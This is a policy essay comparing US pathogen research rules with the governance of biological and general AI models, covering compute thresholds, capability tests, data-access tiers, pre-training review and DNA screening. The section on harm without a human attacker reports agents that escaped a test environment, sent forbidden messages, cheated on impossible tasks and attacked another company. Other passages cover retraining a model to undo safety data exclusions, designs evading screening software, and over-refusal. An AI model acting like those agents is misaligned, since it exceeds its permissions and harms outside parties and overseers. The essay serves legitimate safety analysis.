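The first US rule to single out biological AI models used computation as a proxy for danger. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). These thresholds were to apply until the department set its own.

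A company above the limit had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The tests covered whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop or use biological weapons. This part of the order did not require the company to withhold a model because of a bad result.

The lower limit was probably necessary because biological models are usually much smaller than the leading chatbots, so few would have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the amount of computation used to train a biological model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) cites two models above the limit, ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which works with whole genomes. Their developers left some virus data out of the training, which made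 the models worse at tasks involving viruses. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes EVEScape, which scientists built specifically to predict mutations that help viruses escape immunity. A narrow model like this may need far less computation. The limit could therefore miss a model designed for an ability that worries biosecurity experts, while covering one whose abilities with viruses had been weakened.

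The reporting duty also applied to companies, although most developers of biological models are academics. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Evo 2's developers released their paper the following month.

### From dangerous experiments to dangerous abilities

Pannu and colleagues started instead from the 2024 pathogen policy, which listed nine experimental outcomes in Category 1 and four in Category 2. For each outcome, they gave examples of AI abilities that could help someone achieve it. They recommended testing for the Category 2 abilities first because these could contribute to a pandemic.

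That gives four abilities. Three are designing or predicting changes that make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent in people, or better at escaping their immunity. The fourth is helping someone make or obtain a pathogen with pandemic potential. In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues considered only one ability in their whole table, designing viruses that escape immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated.

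They acknowledged that ordinary laboratory safety gives more attention to common, less serious accidents. They gave priority to pandemics instead because a pandemic could do far more harm and because testing a model for every possible biological harm would take too much work. They rejected lists of pathogens as the basis for testing, because a model might help create something unlisted, but still thought lists useful for controlling access to the organisms.

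The proposed evaluations would take place before a developer releases a model. Governments and developers would agree on standard tests and decide in advance which results are unacceptable and how to respond to them, such as by removing data or limiting who can use the model. But Pannu and colleagues did not propose specific limits, so someone still has to decide how accurately a model can predict transmissibility before it is too dangerous to release.

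Biological models are also harder to test than chatbots, which can answer written questions. The developers of Evo 2 adapted ProteinGym, an existing computer benchmark, to check the model's abilities. A computer benchmark can show that a model predicts known results well, but someone has to make a newly designed virus to find out whether it works. The direct test of the most worrying abilities would be the kind of experiment that the 2026 policy bars from federal funding. Pannu and colleagues therefore favour safer substitutes that measure a related ability, and the US government has asked researchers to develop such "peaceful proxy" tests. A model's success with a harmless virus may not show how well it would do with a dangerous one, so these substitutes will leave some doubt about the models of most concern.

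### What the models can and cannot do

The 2023 order had also directed the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological risk. The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) described the report's aim as helping the country benefit from AI in biotechnology while minimising misuse.

The committee examined three harmful uses: designing molecules such as toxins, making a known pathogen more virulent, and designing a virus from scratch. Models could already do various design and prediction tasks with individual molecules. But they had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease or spreads, according to a figure reproduced in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a University of Virginia blog post about the report. In early 2025, then, the models were weakest at predicting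 virulence and transmissibility, two of the properties at the top of Pannu and colleagues' list.

The committee also found that computer design does not replace laboratory experiments. A second post, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), highlights the committee's preference for an "if-then" approach over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Under this approach, officials decide in advance what development would justify a restriction and act if it happens. For example, they might wait to act until someone collects enough data to train a model that reliably predicts transmissibility. This avoids restricting research too early, but it works only if officials notice the development before the model is public.

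In August 2026 The New York Times (2026) reported that researchers had used the model Evo to generate viruses not found in nature. Evo's developers had left out of its training data any viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and the newspaper wrote that Evo therefore cannot generate viruses that could threaten humans.

This protection is weaker when anyone can download a model and train it further. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of its authors trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This shows that users can at least partly undo the developers' precaution, although the experiment tested only prediction and does not show that the retrained model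 could design a working virus.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also notes that someone still has to make and test a design to find out whether it works. Automation could speed up this step. Hanke and colleagues report that developers are connecting biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories, which can test designs and feed the results into the next round.

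### Restricting data by tier

If users can strengthen a model by adding back data that developers left out to weaken it, regulators might control the data instead. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by what an AI model could learn from it. The name refers to laboratory biosafety levels, but BDL-3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
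|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune escape or resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
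| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune escape, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

Most biological data would remain at BDL-0. At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can run their code on the data without copying it. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and scientists could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

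The proposal covers only newly created data, so it does nothing about the many virus sequences that are already public, including those that people could use to retrain a model such as Evo 2. It would be most useful for measurements that link a virus's genes to what the virus does, because these are expensive to collect and still scarce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements matter most for dangerous abilities, but admit that some models already predict how well viruses replicate and survive from sequences alone. If larger models can also learn to predict virulence and transmissibility from sequences alone, controlling the new measurements would achieve much less.

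The proposal is also meant to avoid several weaknesses of the pathogen rules. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the new rules, because a funding agency such as NIH may not be objective about research it pays for. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as federal grantees, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, since sharing it quickly could save lives.

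Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" because it requires researchers to make vague judgements, yet they use it to define every level from BDL-1 to BDL-4. To address this, they propose that the board translate the levels into specific virus families, types of data and quantities. A laboratory could then check its data against a table without predicting what a future model might learn. But like any list, the table could omit something dangerous. Regular updates would help, and a missing entry would be easier to correct than a definition that every institution interprets differently.

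### Reviewing a model before training

Hanke and colleagues propose using both the lists of abilities and the data levels to decide which models to review before anyone trains them. A review would start if experts could reasonably anticipate that a model would have an ability of concern, or if its developers planned to use data from BDL-1 to BDL-4. Meeting either condition would lead only to a review, like referral under the 2017 pathogen rules.

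Reviewers would then consider how likely the model is to have the ability, how many pathogens it would apply to, whether the model would outperform existing public ones, and how openly its developers plan to release it. Open release affects event likelihood because more people could misuse a model that anyone can download. After weighing the benefits, reviewers could recommend leaving out data, restricting access or, as a last resort, abandoning the model.

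Predicting a model's abilities is easier when its developers build it for one purpose, as with EVEScape, because they know from the start what they hope it will do. This is harder for a broad model such as Evo 2, so the data trigger is useful as a second test that requires less judgement. However, BDL-1 covers ordinary sequences from a very wide range of viruses, including those that infect plants. If Hanke and colleagues' trigger included existing data, many general models trained on large public databases would need a review unless their developers removed the viral sequences first. That could discourage harmless work, although it would also encourage developers to filter their data.

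Hanke and colleagues expect reviews to affect only a small share of models and want them to be voluntary at first. They acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about what is reasonable to anticipate, and that academics may avoid flagging their own projects if they could lose time or funding because of a review. Few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to do the reviews.

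Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding rules or standard procedures for reducing the misuse of biological models. They cite an Epoch AI survey of more than 1,100 models, of which fewer than 1.5% (roughly 16) had any safeguards. The rest were not necessarily dangerous, because most biological models pose no substantial risk. Hanke praised the Evo team's precautions in the New York Times report and said that developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing".

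### The computational clauses of 2024 and 2026

In a 2024 policy, the US government encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a novel agent or toxin. It asked them to assess the risks and benefits, decide whether the work should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and data responsibly. This oversight was voluntary and applied to research from any funding source.

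The 2026 policy replaced that text and did not repeat the recommendation. According to the U.S. Government, purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", such as a listed foreign institution. Such research includes developing models and using them to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that would meet one of its definitions.

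Suppose a US laboratory wants to use AI to make an influenza virus more transmissible:

| Step | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model that could design the virus | Voluntary review by the institution | Not prohibited |
| Use an existing model to design it | Not clearly covered | Not prohibited |
| Make the virus | Mandatory review | No federal funds if the consequences could be significant |

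A federal agency could therefore pay for the design but not for making the virus. The clause does not explicitly exempt computational work from the independent review for less clear cases as well. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, reads the policy's requirements as starting only when someone plans to make or modify an agent, or when an entity of concern is involved. This is the most natural reading, but agencies could confirm it in their guidance.

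The exemption fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which counts dangerous knowledge as a possible harm and includes "informational" and "epistemic" risks among those researchers should consider. A detailed design for a more transmissible virus could be dangerous even if its author does no laboratory work. The government may have preferred an exemption to subjecting a large and useful field to a ban with vague limits. That concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why the voluntary guidance disappeared too.

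Under its new high-risk life sciences policy, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project and sets no deadline for its first meeting, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls the group a new oversight body.

### Regulating the physical step or the model

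The main argument for regulating the physical step is that a design cannot cause a pandemic until someone makes it into a real organism, whether it came from a US model, a foreign one or a scientist working without AI. Governments can inspect laboratories, whereas people can copy a model's weights in minutes. Rules at this stage also leave scientists free to use biological models for the many purposes unrelated to dangerous pathogens.

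A ban on federal funding protects against accidents in funded laboratories, but not against attackers, who would not apply for federal grants. Screening DNA orders is more relevant to that threat. Companies that make DNA for customers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other technology executives and scientists called on lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to Nextgov. The proposal makes sense even though AI companies have an interest in rules that fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

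Screening can fail if a model designs a sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks different. Hanke and colleagues describe research in which biological models produced proteins that screening software missed. The software's developers patched it, and the altered proteins did not work well enough in laboratory tests to be a serious threat. Better models could make such evasion more effective, so screening, a physical safeguard, depends partly on the models' capabilities.

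Whether restricting access to a model is worth adding to screening depends on whom the restriction stops. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people a year would misuse a model to make a pathogen, that screening would stop 90 of them, and that restricting access to the model would stop 50. If the restriction is equally likely to stop anyone, five people get past both controls. If it stops only people whom screening would have caught anyway, ten get past both and the restriction adds nothing. If those ten need the model's help to evade screening, a restriction that keeps them from using it could stop them all.

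Controls on models also have to come early, because developers can filter training data only before training and cannot recall published weights or see how people use them. Early review is therefore most valuable for models that could help users enhance pandemic pathogens or evade screening, especially if the developers intend to release the weights. Rules at the physical step are probably enough for a model that designs industrial enzymes and has neither ability.

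## What carries over from pathogens to AI models

Biological AI models are the easiest case for comparing pathogen rules with AI rules, because they can help someone make the organisms that the pathogen rules cover. The comparison is harder for general-purpose models, which could contribute to cyberattacks and fraud as well as disease, and which people can run without a laboratory.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, tried to transfer NSABB's seven categories of dual use research directly to language models by rewriting each one. They replaced disrupting immunity with outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text. They replaced changing the hosts that an agent can infect with making misuse easier, so that more people can attempt it.

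Some of these translations are loose, and together they cover almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that all powerful generative AI research should count as dual use research of concern. They didn't want to prohibit it, and they valued the label partly because it would make politicians more aware of the technology's influence. But the pathogen categories were meant to pick out a small part of biology for scrutiny. A regulator cannot use a category that covers a whole field to decide which model to examine first.

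*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI can do harm in more ways than pathogens can. Pathogens attack only their hosts' bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists understand increasingly well. AI can do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets and political institutions, few of which are known to be robust. The post adds that there are established systems for reporting disease and handling pathogens safely, but no such standards for AI.

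That last contrast is overstated. Ritterson and Casagrande found in 2017 that the United States had no comprehensive system for tracking accidents in high-containment laboratories, so the post's claim that accident rates have fallen greatly is hard to check. EU law now requires the providers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents. The point about the range of targets is stronger. Researchers can use an epidemic model to estimate the severity of very different viruses in the same units, but an attack on a hospital's computers has little in common with one on a bank's, so general-purpose models are harder to rank by severity than pathogens.

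According to the post, similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields. Whether a difference between them matters depends on which part of the pathogen rules a regulator wants to copy.

### Physical properties and variable abilities

A virus's genes largely determine what it can do in a given host, but a model's abilities depend much more on how people use it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that changing the prompt can significantly change a model's result on a test. A model may also fail at a task when it has to answer from memory but succeed when it can search the web or run code. A model that refuses a dangerous request may answer it once someone has removed its safeguards.

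*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that, for this reason, most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Researchers try to correct this bias by testing versions of a model that do not refuse requests, giving models tools, or making small changes to their weights.

How dangerous a pathogen is also depends on context, since the same virus is less dangerous to people who have some immunity. But a model can gain abilities when someone connects it to new software, while new laboratory software does not make a stored virus more transmissible. The comparison holds only if regulators assess the whole AI system, including the tools, the safeguards and who has access to the weights.

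The 2026 U.S. pathogen policy requires researchers to halt a project that has passed independent review if "the research or context" changes in a way that increases the risk. An equivalent rule for AI would require new tests when a developer connects an old model to new tools, even if the model's weights stay the same.

Vaniver argues in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* that the people who wrote the biosafety levels could assign known pathogens to each one, while AI safety levels have to be speculative because the models they cover do not exist yet. This is a good objection to treating AI safety levels like biosafety levels, but a weaker one to capability thresholds in general, because the US categories for enhanced pathogens also cover organisms that nobody has made.

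### Review before the experiment, tests after training

Federal agencies review a virus experiment before anyone carries it out, because afterwards the dangerous organism already exists. AI developers mostly apply their thresholds to a model during or after training. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its next model will be able to help novices make a biological weapon. The developer can usually still start training, test the model later and add safeguards before release. Under the 2024 policy, a proposal with a 10% chance of producing a transmissible influenza virus would probably have gone to review before the experiment began.

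One reason for this difference is that nobody can forecast a general-purpose model's abilities very well. Another is that a model that stays on a company's servers does not spread by itself the way an escaped virus does. But the order leaves a period when the model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has measured.

In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) pointed out that some risks may arise during training. They studied the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the US controls on listed pathogens, and saw it as a precedent for licensing AI developers before their models are finished. This precedent avoids most of the forecasting problem, because a laboratory has to register and secure a listed agent regardless of what it expects its experiments to show. A licence could similarly require a developer to protect its weights and isolate its test systems before a large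 training run. The regulator would still need a trigger for the licence, and planned training computation is probably the most practical one at that stage.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) also supports formal review in advance. It argues that voluntary pledges about biological AI models are not enough, since society does not rely only on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human subjects or keep live Ebola virus safe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biological research before it begins and reviewing it throughout. Such review is easier for a biological project with a stated aim than for a chatbot that will have millions of uses.

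Testing can itself be risky. *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a 2024 course project by Roberts, compares gain-of-function research with red teaming, in which testers probe a model for weaknesses and unknown abilities. In both, people may bring out a dangerous property to defend against it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share, a concern similar to the one behind the dispute over publishing the ferret studies.

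### Expecting danger and failing to rule it out

The pathogen rules cover a project if experts have reason to expect a dangerous result, whereas AI companies have applied safeguards because they could not show that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 is a good test case because the evidence was inconclusive. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". This uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to apply the safeguards. Under the 2017 pathogen wording, a reviewer could have excluded the model by taking "reasonably anticipated" to mean more likely than not, whereas the 2024 standard of a non-trivial likelihood might have led a reviewer to include it.

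The rules differ most when experts know very little, as with the bat viruses in the EcoHealth Alliance grant, because experts can then neither expect danger nor rule it out.

An invented example shows what each rule costs. Suppose developers test 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and get these results:

| | Evidence points to danger | Evidence is inconclusive | Evidence points to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
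| 10 dangerous models | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 190 harmless models | 6 | 54 | 130 |

A rule that requires a positive expectation of harm covers only models whose test results support that expectation, while a "cannot rule out" rule also covers models whose results are inconclusive.

| Rule | Models covered | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive expectation | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Cannot rule out | 69 | 60 | 1 |

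The stricter rule catches 5 more dangerous models but also produces 54 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra dangerous model. It is worth having if missing a dangerous model is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

Most dangerous models that are missed would not cause a catastrophe. If 1 in 10,000 did, and the catastrophe killed a million people, each miss would kill 100 people on average. Most people would accept 11 unnecessary sets of content filters to prevent those deaths, but they might not accept 11 cancelled research projects if one of those would have led to a vaccine that saved thousands. The balance would also change completely if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

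Biologists already use a similar rule for some decisions. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* describes a principle in the main US laboratory safety manual, which is to impose stricter safeguards than necessary when there is too little data to determine the risk. The post leaves open how this would work in an AI laboratory without obstructing research on less familiar models. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision is one answer, since the company tightened security and blocked certain uses while it continued to study the model.

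The rule becomes less useful as models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not rule out harmful abilities in some of their models. If better models turned nearly all the reassuring results in the table into inconclusive ones, the rule would cover nearly all 200 models and no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The 2025 edition found that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Taken literally, this would put every model in the category, so companies must be using some unstated standard for how much doubt they will accept, which makes "rule out" about as vague as "reasonably anticipated".

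Tests are more useful for ruling out a dangerous ability than for showing that a model is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Treating failure as a sign of safety assumes that the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

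### The first judgement and the second

In both fields, the people under review usually make the first judgement. A biologist declares whether a project meets the definition, and an AI company tests its own model against its own thresholds. Wain-Hobson approves of giving researchers this responsibility because they know their own work.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that bioethicists disagree about whether scientists can regulate themselves. Some expect self-regulation to work if scientists take part in good faith, while others doubt that scientists are competent to assess security risks. A virologist may understand a virus very well and know little about terrorism. AI companies have the same limitation, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that these companies also need to promote the products whose risks they assess.

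The fields differ more in outside oversight. A federal agency has to look for dangerous projects that the researchers failed to identify, and it can refuse to fund them. An AI company may face no outside check unless a law requires one or the company invites it. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined limited records at OpenAI for six days, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. They did not assess a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own networks because it fell outside the period their data covered. The inquiry produced useful public information within limits that OpenAI had set.

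In the satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the AI companies' security failures as a series of leaks from virus laboratories whose owners boast about how dangerous their viruses are. An imaginary member of the public grows increasingly puzzled that these laboratories regulate themselves. Rasmussen points out that real virologists, by contrast, work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

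She is right that virology has more layers of oversight. Her claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks, and are not allowed to, is harder to accept, because the dispute over the ferret studies was about whether federally funded virologists had taken such risks. Outside review did not settle the dispute, but it did force both sides to explain their reasons.

### Funding conditions, company policies and laws

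The pathogen policies rely mainly on federal funding to secure compliance. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds that this leaves gaps in the regulation of other research and in the government's knowledge of it. The 2026 policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures. Failing to do so may affect their eligibility for funding later, but that gives a company that never wants a federal grant little reason to comply.

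Funding conditions carry over poorly from pathogen research to AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis observed that the leading AI developers mostly rely on private money, so a funding condition would miss the most important ones. It could still reach academic developers of biological AI models, many of whom depend on grants.

Laws can cover private companies directly. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) calls California's SB 53 the first safety statute for the most advanced AI models. It applies to large developers regardless of who funds them, so in this respect it reaches further than the federal policy on dangerous pathogen research. But SB 53 demands fairly little of these developers and lets them choose their own thresholds and responses, while the pathogen policy imposes a ban that researchers cannot change.

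Company policies can be more specific than either, but a company can change them. They also do not bind competitors, which led Anthropic to weaken its commitments in 2026.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis warned that one country's rules might not prevent misuse in another, a limit that applies to pathogens too. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* describes a Chinese system that combines legal prohibitions, technical risk classes, ethical norms for scientists, laboratory procedures and institutional reviews of AI. It also reports that the International Dialogue on AI Safety, meeting in London in April 2026, recommended tiered oversight and international coordination on screening DNA orders. A treaty has banned biological weapons for decades, but the forum post on biorisk found no comparable international law against developing or misusing dangerous AI.

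### Harm without a human attacker

A pathogen can reproduce and evolve, but it has no aims and does not look for a way out of a laboratory. Most laboratory accidents begin with a human error, and deliberate misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. The likelihood of an accident or misuse therefore depends mainly on what people do.

AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks, have made this division incomplete. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. CBS News adds that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages they were not supposed to be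 able to send, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some had received impossible tasks and used the messages to find ways to cheat.

No human attacker had told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Unlike a typical laboratory accident, the incident resulted from the agents' own choice of actions, though it could still be called an accident because OpenAI did not intend it. *The Singapore Consensus* explains that estimating the likelihood of harm from an AI system requires assessing its *propensities*, meaning how inclined it is to use its abilities in harmful ways. Pathogen rules have no equivalent assessment. A threshold defined by how much a model helps people make weapons does not measure propensities either.

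Several safeguards together could provide far less protection against an AI system that keeps trying than an estimate based on random failures would suggest. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, each of which fails at random 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose an AI agent can attack three barriers one after another, with a 1% chance of success per attempt and 100 attempts at each. Its chance of getting past one barrier is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and its chance of getting past all three is about 25%. Real barriers are not this simple, and a good monitoring system would stop an agent long before its hundredth attempt.

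Booth describes the immediate consequences for Hugging Face as limited, although similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. Under a rule based only on the harm done, the incident would count for little. Ritterson and Casagrande's argument for recording near misses applies here, because the same failures could precede a much more harmful incident. CBS News reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had reached external networks during tests, apparently on a smaller scale. A shared record of such cases would be useful even if none of them caused serious damage.

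AI developers can run the same agent thousands of times in a simulated network and count how often it tries to escape, whereas biologists cannot ethically release a dangerous virus thousands of times to see how often it causes an outbreak. Likelihood estimates may therefore improve faster for AI agents than they have for laboratory accidents, provided that agents behave the same way inside the simulation as outside it and that the simulation is isolated.

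### Copies and speed

A virus copies itself, but each generation takes time. If every infected person infects two others after three days, one infection leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth generation, a month later. A company can start 1,000 copies of an AI agent almost at once.

The copies are easier to stop while they run on computers the company controls. It can shut them all down or change the safeguards for every user on the same day, whereas health officials cannot recall a virus from the people it has infected. This advantage disappears once someone steals or publishes the weights. Grinbaum and Adomaitis noted in 2023 that researchers had already found cheap ways to reproduce capable language models, so that individuals and very small organisations could run their own. They contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which require rare and closely monitored materials. Dangerous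 pathogens are somewhere in between, since they can multiply but still take skill and equipment to handle.

The number of copies also affects how likely a serious incident is. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of causing one, a single agent would take about 27 years on average to do so. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance of an incident is about 11% every day. Copies of the same model are not really independent, because a situation that makes one misbehave will often make others misbehave too. Failures may be rarer than this calculation suggests but involve many agents at once.

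Ranking projects by severity alone is reliable only if they differ more in how severe the harm could be than in how likely it is. This is less often true of AI models. One developer might run a model in ten supervised sessions, while another runs an equally capable model in ten million unsupervised ones. The number of sessions alone differs by a factor of a million, far more than staff numbers differ between two virus laboratories. A capability threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models need scrutiny, but the safeguards should depend on how many copies will run and what they can access.

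Rules for AI also have to change faster. The White House must review the 2026 pathogen policy at least every four years, but a four-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons twice between February and May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* suggests that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within months.

### Useful work caught by the rules

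Critics in both fields complain that triggers based on severity catch too much useful work. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an opinion piece, claims that applying the original biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5 to every new model would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic (2025) had described the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because they concern different models and a narrowly aimed filter can still block many harmless questions. Published rates of wrongly refused questions would help show how much useful work the safeguards block.

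Grinbaum and Adomaitis also worried that strict rules could harm open science by keeping researchers from putting models online, and that small or less established teams would find it hardest to comply. Restricting access to weights does have these drawbacks, but they are smaller if a rule covers only the few models with the most dangerous abilities, which small teams can rarely afford to train.

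The dispute about pathogens is similar. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff wrote in the *Baltimore Sun* that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had confused gain-of-function research with its dangerous subset, and challenged them to name one case in which the dangerous kind had helped develop diagnostics, drugs or vaccines. He strongly supports work on natural viruses. When Andes hantavirus spread on a cruise ship, for example, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that it does not spread easily between people.

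His reply works if officials restrict only the research he would. But in 2025, NIH suspended tuberculosis research that had nothing to do with making new pandemic viruses. A broad definition is easier to defend when research that meets it gets only a quick check.

### Frequent smaller harms

A trigger for catastrophes will miss harms that are individually small. If criminals used a model to commit 400,000 frauds that cost the victims $5,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion. That is twice the damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but no single incident would come close to it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention other effects that risk assessments tend to overlook, such as how language models gradually influence the way people write and the values their language carries.

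A threshold based on how much a model helps attackers also leaves out accidents, such as a careless student following the model's advice and infecting a colleague. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that work on AI and biology has focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI will probably let more people attempt more ambitious experiments, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

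Supporters of severity thresholds can answer that other rules should deal with these harms. Frequent harms leave records, so regulators can estimate their likelihood and use ordinary risk limits, which they cannot yet do for engineered pandemics. This answer is convincing only where those rules exist. Consumer protection law already covers fraud, but new opportunities for laboratory accidents will require better training and supervision, including in places that have never had a biosafety committee.

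### Disputed definitions

*Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* recommends avoiding the term "gain of function" where possible, because people use it for everything from making a plant more resistant to drought to making H5N1 influenza spread between mammals. Defining a category of research by its possible consequences solves this problem but creates others. Grinbaum and Adomaitis complain that earlier guidance on dual use research told scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They thought this wording suited lawyers and regulators better than biologists.

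*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy organisations, 74% of whom called for clearer rules on AI and biology. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research that experts and AI systems could use in their reviews. Such criteria would be especially useful in applying the undefined phrase "substantial risk".

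AI developers can write precise definitions more easily, for example by setting a threshold score on a standard test, but that threshold may be too high or too low. They can use the test score as an early warning and base the final judgement on a broader description, such as "significantly help".

Ritterson and Casagrande hoped biology could eventually avoid much of this dispute. They argued that with enough accident data, officials could define each biosafety level by the maximum risk it allows instead of by the organism's properties. The riskiest experiments would remain under tight control, and others would face fewer unnecessary restrictions. AI regulators could aim for the same change. The agents' failures in simulated tests are probably the best place to start collecting the data.
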